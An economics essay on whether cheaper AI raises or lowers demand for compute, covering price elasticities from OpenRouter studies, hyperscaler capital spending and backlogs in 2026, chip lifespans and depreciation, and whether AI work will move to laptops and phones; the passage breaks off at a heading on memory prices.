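Compute takes over the whole wage bill only if it stays scarce or if demand has an elasticity of at least 1. The chip shortages of 2026 show that scarcity is realistic for a while. But in the top row, $960 billion of the spending is profit for whoever controls the chips, which is a very strong incentive to make more. How long scarcity lasts depends mainly on how quickly the industry can add chip factories and power supplies.

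Even the lowest spending figure in the table offers little support for the commoditisation thesis. If compute cost 4% of a wage bill worth 60% of GDP, spending on it would be 2.4% of GDP, four times the share spent on computing hardware in early 2025. This result depends on the invented figure of $2 an hour. At 50 cents an hour, the share would be 0.6%, the same as in early 2025.

Firms also have to check what machines produce. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI only if the compute, including failed attempts, and the human time for review and correction cost no more than doing the task by hand. Suppose each machine hour in the example needs six minutes of checking by a worker paid $50 an hour. Each machine hour then costs $7, of which $2 is compute. Halving the cost of compute lowers the total by 14%, but firms would have to buy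 twice as much machine work to keep spending on compute from falling, which requires an elasticity of about 4.5. Cheaper chips therefore do most to raise spending on chips when people trust AI enough to leave it unsupervised.

### How buyers respond to the price of AI

Most of the evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used 32,539 daily observations from 2025 to estimate how demand responds to price. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55, but this understates buyers' response because better models usually cost more. Several companies may host the same open-weight model at different prices, so they also compared hosts of the same model, which raised the estimate to 1.08. Also allowing for lasting differences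 between hosts gave 1.11.

A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, as PC makers did in the 1990s, so demand in the whole market must respond less than this. OpenRouter's software also often chooses the host itself, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, but they leave open the possibility of a larger response over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

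Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared 261 versions of models on the same marketplace between February 2024 and May 2026. After allowing for capability, speed and other features, they estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. They think, with good reason, that this is too low, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 would lose proportionally fewer sales than it gained in price, and so would already have raised its price. Their other estimates range from 0.87, based on changes in list prices, to about 2, based on sellers' margins and the prices of models with different features. All of these estimates are for single products. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 100 trillion tokens for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also found a weak response to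 price, but they too were comparing individual models.

A sale in 2026 came closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter discounted two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI cut its own prices three days into the sale. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold when prices were 60% lower, and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold when prices were 90% lower. Those figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, and spending on both models rose.

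The sale does not fully support the title. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors, so much of the extra use came from customers switching models. The models had also been released less than three weeks before the discounts began, so their use would probably have been growing anyway. Daily use was 38% higher after the sale than during it, even though prices had doubled. OpenRouter attributes this increase mostly to a few very large customers.

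Studies of rented cloud servers come closer to measuring demand for hardware itself. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013 and later estimates between about 0.5 and 0.94. Because the studies used different methods, this apparent decline may not be real, though it resembles the weakening in computer demand after 2000.

The growth of the OpenRouter marketplace cannot settle whether more efficient AI needs less hardware. Its use rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year, which would imply a price elasticity of about 2.9. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, which would imply an elasticity of about 19. Neither figure is a believable measure of how people respond to price,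 because many of the tokens came from customers new to the platform.

Still, the two price series show that buyers took most of the improvement as better models instead of lower bills. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. A weaker model would have to be more than 50 times cheaper to make up for that on their lowest estimate of how strongly use responds to price, and about four times cheaper on their highest. The short-run evidence therefore counts against Nadella's version of the argument, in which falling prices increase use, and fits better with the version in which efficiency is used to make AI more capable.

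### Which uses are close to saturation?

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that there is no natural saturation point in the demand for compute from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A model can always try a longer chain of thought or check more alternatives. But the argument holds only while the extra compute produces better answers that somebody will pay for.

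For some tasks, people already seem fairly content with the models they have. Demirer and colleagues found that translators used much weaker models than programmers did and paid just 17 cents per million tokens of input. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming use within nine weeks as better ones arrive, while its share of translation use does not decline during the first year. This is partly because customers were still adopting each model for much of that year. Programming accounts for about half of the use that OpenRouter classifies, so saturation in translation would barely affect the total.

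Models are also becoming able to do work they could not do before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A customer who wants a day's work done may well pay for far more compute than one who wants a question answered. This is the strongest evidence that AI in 2026 was not a finished product like the PC of 2000. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from problems with checkable answers.

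In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their view fits the slow rebuilding of factories around electric motors. If they are right, Epoch AI could still be correct about how much work AI will eventually replace, but companies that build data centres for that work could go bankrupt before it arrives.

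By early 2026, the American labour market showed little sign that AI was replacing workers. Esposito and Zhang compared industries with more and less exposure to language models and found no clear difference in the rates at which businesses were adding and cutting jobs. Their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI gradually, but the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

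## AI hardware spending, prices and use, 2025 to December 2026

In 2026 AI hardware became more expensive, although the answers it produces became cheaper. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $410 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and planned to spend nearly 80% more in 2026. Part of the increase covered higher prices for memory and other components, but most of it paid for more machines, which customers were using about as fast as the companies could install them.

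### What the four largest buyers are spending

In the spring, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $725 billion in 2026. At the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the planned total at $720 billion to $740 billion. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures, except for Microsoft's growth rate, which is calculated from the others.

| Company | July–September 2026 | Change in a year | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
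|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | +84% | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft has lowered its forecast of capital expenditure twice since the spring, for reasons other than weaker demand. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) expected to spend $190 billion. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to $175 billion because it now assumed that its buildings would last 25 years instead of 15. Accountants commonly treat a lease as a purchase if it covers at least three-quarters of an asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many of Microsoft's future leases will no longer count as capital expenditure.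 In October the company cut another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

Leases also explain why Microsoft's growth looks so slow in the table. Its cash spending on equipment and buildings more than doubled in a year, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese account of the results.

By the end of September the four companies had spent just over $515 billion. Their plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. But Amazon would have to cut its quarterly spending by almost half to match its forecast, which seems unlikely. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for Amazon include finance leases, whereas Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending, so the year's total on his measure will probably be higher than planned.

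None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion. *A pivotal shift* (Nusca, 2026) reports a forecast by the rating agency S&P Global that also covers Oracle and SpaceX. S&P expects the six companies' spending to rise from $470 billion in 2025 to $870 billion in 2026 and more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, then flatten in 2028. If S&P is right, spending will level off as the commoditisation thesis predicts, but at almost three times its 2025 level.

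Assuming American GDP of about $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026, the four companies' spending rose from the equivalent of 1.3% of GDP to 2.3%, which is close to the averages for American railway building in the nineteenth century. These percentages are not true shares of GDP, because some of the data centres are abroad and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses. The 2026 figure is much higher than the 1.21% of GDP that all American businesses invested in computers in early 2026, mainly because it includes buildings and power equipment.

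Nusca also reports that American investment in information processing equipment has overtaken investment in housing, at $752 billion a year against $748 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures are adjusted for inflation. That adjustment can distort such comparisons, as it did for computers in the 1990s, so equipment's small lead over housing matters less than the 51% rise in equipment spending since early 2021.

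### Cheaper answers from more expensive machines

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may mean the price of an answer of a given quality, the rent for an hour on a given chip, or the price of new chips, memory and data centres. These prices can move in opposite directions, because

cost of an answer = hourly rent ÷ answers per hour

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 answers in that time, each answer costs 0.2 cents. If the rent then rises 50% to $3, but better software lets the same chip produce 4,000 answers an hour, each answer costs 0.075 cents, which is 62.5% less.

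Something similar happened in 2026, consistent with the 71% yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices that Zhang and colleagues found. On its July call, Microsoft reported that the throughput of Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, had risen fourfold since the start of the year, and that a new in-house voice model had cut chip costs in one of its business products by 89%. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it does, Muse will need more than ten times as much use to keep the same chips busy.

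Suppliers do not have to pass these savings on to customers, though. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, partly attributed the strong results for the September quarter to engineers who had freed up capacity, and said token prices for high-quality models had been higher than expected. When customers are waiting for capacity, a company that gets more output from its chips can sell the extra output at the going price. The same improvement would lower prices much more if there were a glut of capacity.

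Rents for existing chips reflect the shortage more directly. In July Hood cited prices in the spot market, where buyers get capacity at short notice, as a sign that demand exceeded supply, but she gave no figures. Competition from newer chips still limits the rent on older ones. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the old one, or even that much if the customer also pays for electricity. A shortage raises both rents, even while the new chip makes each answer cheaper.

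New equipment became more expensive. Microsoft estimated in April that higher component prices would add about $25 billion to its 2026 spending, including $5 billion in the June quarter. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that higher memory and storage costs were still raising Microsoft's spending in the September quarter. Chips and other short-lived equipment made up about two-thirds of the company's spending in the spring. If the whole $25 billion went toward that equipment, the equipment cost roughly a quarter more than it otherwise would have.

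The shortage caused by the AI boom also made ordinary computers more expensive, although cheap computers were one of the precedents for the commoditisation thesis. In April Microsoft expected a sharp fall in its revenue from Windows on new PCs, and attributed about a third of the fall to a smaller PC market, as memory costs pushed up prices.

### How much of the increase is inflation?

Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, 61% more than the year before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That implies it spent about $118 billion in 2025. Component inflation accounted for about 35% of the planned $72 billion increase. Without it, planned spending would have been $165 billion, a rise of 40%.

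If component inflation accounted for the same 13% of all four companies' budgets, it made up about $95 billion, or 30%, of their $320 billion increase. This estimate is rough because Alphabet designs many of its own AI chips and each company has its own contracts with memory makers. Still, the increase is too large for higher prices to explain most of it.

Microsoft planned to buy 40% more even though prices had risen by about 15%. Demand at any given price must therefore have grown a great deal, as models improved and more customers wanted them.

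The rise in component prices could also create misleading evidence for the thesis later. If memory makers add enough capacity for prices to return to their old level, Microsoft could buy the same equipment for 13% less. Total spending would fall and hardware would get cheaper, even though demand for AI had not saturated.

### Tokens, customers and revenue

Google publishes the best series on use, which counts the tokens that outside customers' software sends through its models. The first capital expenditure figure in the table comes from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, and the others come from Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates.

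| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Alphabet's capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 7bn | $24bn |
| January–March 2026 | over 16bn | about $36bn |
| April–June 2026 | about 22bn | about $45bn |
| July–September 2026 | nearly 32bn | $51bn |

The token count for early 2026 is from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the next count is from Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the latest is from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

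Over the year, token use grew about 4.6-fold while Alphabet's yearly rate of investment roughly doubled, partly because chips and software improved. The amount of useful work per token also varies. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a question that an older model would have answered in fifty, so some of the growth came from longer answers. The count also leaves out Google's own products, such as search, which run on the same data centres.

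Revenue grew more slowly than tokens. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the September quarter, 103% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Revenue from rented computing grew by less than that, because Google has started selling complete systems built around its own AI chip, the TPU, and those sales contributed meaningfully to the increase.

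In October, Microsoft reported quarterly revenue for Azure, its cloud service, for the first time. Revenue grew 48%, compared with 43% in the previous quarter and 40% in the one before (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Azure also rents out computing for non-AI work, so its AI revenue was probably growing faster than the total. In the March quarter, Microsoft put its AI business's revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123%.

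The number of paid Copilot seats has also grown, from 20 million in April to more than 30 million in July. The list price is $30 a month, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that many customers get 20 to 40% off. Thirty million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at full price, or $6.5 billion if every customer got 40% off. Either amount would be large for a software business but small next to $170 billion of capital expenditure.

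Microsoft increasingly charges for use on top of the monthly fee. The number of Copilot customers paying this way grew by more than 75% in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). This affects when demand saturates, because a firm needs only one seat per employee but can keep buying more work from AI agents for as long as the work is worth the price.

### What the backlogs are worth

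Cloud companies also report backlogs, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. Google Cloud's backlog grew from $155 billion in September 2025 to $514 billion in June 2026. Microsoft's was $678 billion in June 2026 and $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. It did not grow that quarter, but it was still 73% larger than a year before.

Much of Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI. In June the backlog was up 84% over the year, but only 25% without OpenAI's contracts. For both figures to be true, OpenAI must have accounted for at least $217 billion, about a third of the total. Microsoft's existing cloud revenue is much more diverse, with nearly 90% in the year to June coming from customers other than the leading AI developers.

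Whether OpenAI can pay for everything it has ordered depends on how quickly its revenue grows. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Even a company growing by 64% a year would add only about 9%, or $4 billion, in two months, which rounding or a change in accounting could hide. But OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments to its partners equals 28 years of revenue at the November rate, so its revenue cannot stay flat for many quarters if it is to pay for them.

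Backlogs are better evidence of demand than forecasts because customers have signed contracts, but they are weaker evidence that those customers will pay. Jay Cooke's bank had a contract to sell railway bonds in 1873 and failed because it could not find enough buyers.

### Does the revenue cover the cost?

Warren and Gildea put AI infrastructure revenue at 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They estimate that revenue must grow by 64% a year for the next two years to cover the data centres that companies have already committed to. That growth would multiply revenue by 2.7, to almost four times the present yearly cost, which implies that costs will rise to about that level.

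AI revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost after two years. At 40% a year it would cover only 73%, and if it doubled every year it would cover 149%. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but AI revenue would fall well short of the cost if it grew at the same rate. Microsoft's AI business was growing at almost twice the required rate in early 2026. The required growth is therefore achievable, but it leaves little room for a slowdown, and growth rates usually fall as a business gets larger.

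Companies can also cancel some of the commitments. Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still reduce orders for chips that have not arrived, which would lower the amount by which revenue has to grow. These cuts would also turn a shortage of revenue into a fall in hardware sales.

### How long chips stay useful

All such estimates depend on how long a chip keeps earning money. Google spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years, while Kshirsagar estimated that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years. Servers and networking make up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure, or some $33 billion in the September quarter. Spread over six years, that equipment adds $5.6 billion a year to Google's expenses. Spread over three, it would add $11 billion. Assuming a longer life therefore raises a company's reported profits in the early years, so its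 depreciation schedule is poor evidence of how long the chips will last.

A chip is worth running for as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power, space and maintenance. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If newer chips push its rent down by 20% a year, the rent will cover those running costs for about seven years. If the rent halves every year, it will cover them for a little over two years. Google's schedule and Kshirsagar's estimate could therefore both be right under different market conditions.

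The shortage in 2026 supported the longer estimate of chips' useful lives, since buyers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones. A glut would shorten those lives when owners were already struggling to find customers, because rents would fall towards the cost of running the chips.

The next table shows how much this could change Warren and Gildea's figure. It assumes that they used a six-year life for chips and other short-lived equipment, that this equipment is 65% of a data centre's cost, that the rest lasts 25 years, and that depreciation is half of yearly costs.

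| Life of chips | Yearly depreciation per $100 invested | Share of yearly cost that revenue covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $12.20 | 143% |
| 3 years | $23.10 | 99% |
| 2 years | $33.90 | 76% |

If the chips last only three years, the comfortable margin disappears. Chip lifespan is probably the biggest uncertainty in judging whether AI data centres pay for themselves, and nobody can settle it until the large purchases of 2025 and 2026 are several years old.

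If the four companies stopped expanding, chip makers would lose fewer sales the sooner existing equipment had to be replaced. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, which brings their total for 2024 to 2026 to roughly $1.4 trillion. If 65% of that went on short-lived equipment, replacing it at unchanged prices would cost about $150 billion a year with a six-year life and $300 billion with a three-year life. The companies spent about $475 billion on such equipment in 2026. Without expansion, their purchases would therefore fall by about two-thirds with a six-year life and a little over a third with a three-year life. The fall would be larger if replacements were cheaper.

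### Who keeps the profit

Nvidia has so far kept an unusually large share of its revenue after paying to make its products. In the quarter to October 2025, its gross margin was about 73%, so a product that sold for $100 cost about $27 to make. Competition could make chips much cheaper without any technical progress. If it forced Nvidia's margin down to 50%, the same product would sell for about $54, or 46% less.

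Nvidia's own customers are the companies best placed to reduce its dominance. Microsoft reports that its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it uses, and by July the chip was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Google sells TPU systems to other companies, so it competes directly with Nvidia.

The 30% figure is Microsoft's own claim, and it does not show that Maia is a better chip. If Microsoft could make a chip for $40 that did half the work of a $100 Nvidia chip, it would get 25% more work per dollar from the weaker chip. Suppliers' high margins therefore make it worthwhile for customers to build mediocre substitutes. Microsoft was still preparing to install next-generation systems from Nvidia and its rival AMD, so its own chips had not replaced outside suppliers.

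If Google and Microsoft succeed, some of Nvidia's profit will go to companies that both design chips and run data centres. This only partly fits the thesis's claim about profit. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, stressed to investors that a TPU system combines hardware, software, storage and networking. Such a system is much closer to Christensen's integrated product than to a box of standard parts.

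Even standard parts can be very profitable, as memory chips were in 2026. Several manufacturers make them to common specifications, so a buyer can usually switch suppliers, but there were not enough chips that year and prices soared. Much of Microsoft's extra $25 billion went to suppliers of that kind. Standardisation lowers prices only if manufacturers can expand production, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

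Microsoft still earned a gross margin of 65% on cloud services in the June quarter, though this was down from a year earlier because of its investment in AI. Meanwhile, AI models were becoming easier to substitute for one another. The number of Microsoft customers building with models from several developers grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft reported that one of its cheap models matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel. Models for routine work seem to have become more of a commodity than the chips that run them.

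### Cash, debt and electricity

AI spending has used up most of the cash that once made the boom look safe. Free cash flow, the money a business has left after paying for its investments, totaled $62 billion for the four companies in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was positive in the September quarter. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

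Investors had begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although investors seem to have worried mainly about slower growth in search advertising. Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose.

More data-centre construction now depends on outside money. Meta is providing 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, so other investors must provide about $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capital expenditure for now, but the payments will be due whether or not there are enough customers, as they were on American railway bonds. Companies with weaker finances are paying more to borrow. In September the Japanese investment group SoftBank was considering selling more than $11 billion of junk bonds, a riskier kind of company debt, to pay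 for its stake in OpenAI.

Electricity also limits how fast companies can expand, so they describe data centres in gigawatts instead of floor space. Microsoft has been adding about one gigawatt a quarter. Four gigawatts, a year of additions at that rate, would use 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year if run continuously. That is a little under 1% of American electricity consumption, although some of Microsoft's sites are in other countries.

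A shortage of power limits the number of chips that a company can run, but not necessarily what it spends on them. If a site cannot get more electricity, its owner can still replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Microsoft reports a 40% gain in work per watt from running its own models on Maia 200. Scarce power could therefore lead companies to replace chips sooner, even as it slowed the construction of new sites.

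In July an analyst asked Microsoft what it would do if the industry had built too much. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that most of the spending went on chips with fairly short delivery times, so Microsoft could buy fewer of them and could also delay buildings. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, when a railway investment boom ended in a financial panic.

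Alphabet has committed itself more heavily. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, for equipment, energy and other items, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that some of these run past 2031. The two sums together equal more than five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Hood's answer is reassuring for Microsoft's shareholders but much less so for its suppliers, because Microsoft would stop buying chips first.

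## Will AI move to personal devices as computing did?

The companies building data centres are betting that people will keep sending their AI work there. Computing once moved from shared mainframes to personal computers, and AI might move to personal devices in the same way. By late 2026 a well-equipped laptop could handle most everyday questions. But a data centre could usually answer them with less hardware and electricity, and long tasks were much harder to move to a laptop.

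### The case for another PC

Ahn compares today's AI to the mainframe age and expects each device to adapt a centrally trained model to its owner, for example by adjusting a small part of the model or by looking things up in the owner's files. Many phones and laptops already have circuits designed for this kind of calculation. A local model can respond quickly, work without an internet connection and keep private data on the device.

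Ahn also expects personal AI to make models more varied. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one blind spot could lead them all to make the same bad trade. The worry is reasonable, but personal versions adapted from the same few downloadable models would probably share many blind spots.

AI work could move to personal devices even if local models remain worse than the best ones. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intelligence per Watt* that PCs took over work from mainframes once PCs were good enough for their users, even though mainframes were still more powerful.

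### The case for staying in the data centre

Ben Thompson argues the opposite in Stratechery's *Thin Is In*. A "thin client", such as a mainframe terminal, is a device that only passes work to a computer elsewhere, while a "thick client", such as a PC, does the work itself. Chatting with an AI model requires only a text box and a connection, so the cheapest phone gives the same answers as an expensive one. Agents, which carry out whole tasks, require even less from the device because the user doesn't have to see the steps.

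Thin clients, which depend on a central server, have failed before. Sun Microsystems promoted a "network computer" of this kind in the 1990s, but PCs got cheaper so quickly that it had little to offer. In 2026, however, PCs were getting more expensive. Thompson concedes that a text box is often worse than a well-designed button, but this hardly helps the case for local AI, since a button can also send a request to a data centre.

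### What limits a laptop

A model has to fit in the device's memory. With a common form of compression, each parameter takes four bits, so a billion parameters take half a gigabyte. To produce a token, the chip must also read every parameter that the token uses. Its speed for one user therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters used per token

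The table applies this to three devices that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested. The last two columns are theoretical limits, because other programs and the record of the conversation also need memory.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model | Top speed with a 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 16 billion parameters | 30 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 256 billion | 273 tokens/s |
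| Nvidia B200 data-centre chip | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 384 billion | 4,000 tokens/s |

Models that divide their parameters among "experts", as DeepSeek's V3 does, avoid the bandwidth limit but not the memory limit. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports 8 to 12 tokens per second for an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on a top MacBook Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and reaches 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop.

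Better models have done far more for local AI than better laptops have. The MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. Over the same period, the top score among open-weight models that could run on it rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model ability. These scores are for uncompressed models, and the compressed versions that run on a laptop are slightly worse. A model that scored 46 needed only 15 GB of memory, so it would fit on a 32 GB laptop. But with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, that laptop would produce fewer than seven tokens per second and take more than seven minutes to write a 3,000-token answer.

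### Sharing one copy of a model

A data-centre chip can read a model's parameters once and use them to produce the next token for many people, a method called batching. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous queries on a B200 from one to 64, the chip's power use rose only 3.5-fold. Energy per query for an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6,449 joules to 548. At that batch size, the B200 gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max running the same model for one user. These measurements leave out cooling, and including it would narrow the gap somewhat.

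A data centre can also keep its machines busy, as central power stations did. In an invented example, a $2,400 machine lasts three years. It costs $2.19 per hour of use if its owner uses it for AI one hour a day, but $0.15 if a data centre runs it 14.4 hours a day. If batching lets the machine serve 16 people at once, the hardware costs about one cent per person per hour.

If the user owns the machine anyway, running AI on it adds only the cost of electricity, about 4 cents an hour for a machine that draws 240 watts at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than the data centre's 15 cents without batching, but more than its one cent with batching. The data centre's operator must also pay for power, buildings and staff, and will want a profit, so the user's own machine could still be cheaper.

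If running the model requires $800 of extra memory, the upgrade alone costs the user $0.73 per hour of use. Local AI is therefore most attractive when a useful model runs on a computer people would have bought anyway.

### How many questions can local models answer?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local machines on about a million questions. Roughly half were real requests to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the questions, the best of 2024 on 48.7% and the best of 2025 on 71.3%. Sending each question to whichever local model handled it best raised the 2025 figure to 88.7%.

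The investor Tunguz uses the higher figure to argue that AI will move from data centres to personal devices, as computing moved from mainframes. But the researchers could pick the best model only because they had already seen how each one did. This makes a big difference on multiple-choice questions, since 20 models guessing at random among ten choices would include at least one correct answer about 88% of the time. The same method made local models look better than the best cloud models on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to having more than 20 local models to choose from and only three cloud models.

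Even 71.3% is not the share of real requests that a typical laptop could handle. It matches a simple average of the four tests, in which two sets of exam questions count for half, although they make up less than 4% of all the questions. The best local model, gpt-oss-120B, did better on chat (89%) than on reasoning problems (65%). A chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model that was not the best available. Most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory, according to Ackerman (2026) in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, and gpt-oss-120B takes up 63 GB.

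The study's main measure, intelligence per watt, is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip uses while answering. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The measure does not include how long an answer takes. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, an iPhone 16 Pro scored about seven times higher than an M4 Max but took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. The phone still used less than half as much energy per question.

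### Sending only the hard questions away

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. A program called a router sent easy queries to small local models and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. The table compares this with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

| Router's accuracy | Energy saved | Compute saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
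| 80% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

Most of the savings come from using smaller models, not from moving the work to personal devices. A cloud company could batch requests to the same small models on its own chips and probably save even more energy. The cost column is also a poor guide to a laptop owner's savings, because it uses hosted-model prices and treats the smallest model as free.

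In the simulation, every misrouted query goes to the large model, so the router's mistakes waste compute but don't produce wrong answers. In practice, it can be hard to tell when a task is too difficult for a small model. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, estimates that a model on his own hardware could do 70% of the tasks he uses agents for. But he often can't tell in advance which tasks those are, so he hesitates to use the local model for important work under time pressure. He mostly uses it for simple, repetitive jobs, such as checking 3,000 note files for broken links.

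### How far behind are local models?

The latest direct measurement of models on consumer hardware is from August 2025. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag could be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

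The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a score that a closed model first achieved 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

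Few people could run the leading open-weight models at home. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at four bits each would fill the memory of eleven 128 GB laptops. Hegghammer estimates that equipment for models of this class would cost £30,000 to £40,000, so he pays a data centre to run open-weight models. The model he uses most costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some hosts also promise not to store users' data, which weakens the privacy argument for local AI. Open-weight models have thus made AI cheaper without moving it out of the data centre.

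A lag of a few months could matter a lot for long tasks, though it matters little for simple questions. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, a local model 6 to 12 months behind the best models could manage tasks only a third to a tenth as long. If the best models could complete 27-hour tasks, the local model could complete tasks of at most three to nine hours, depending on the lag. This assumes that the lag is the same for long tasks as for ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has established for consumer hardware.

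### Memory became expensive

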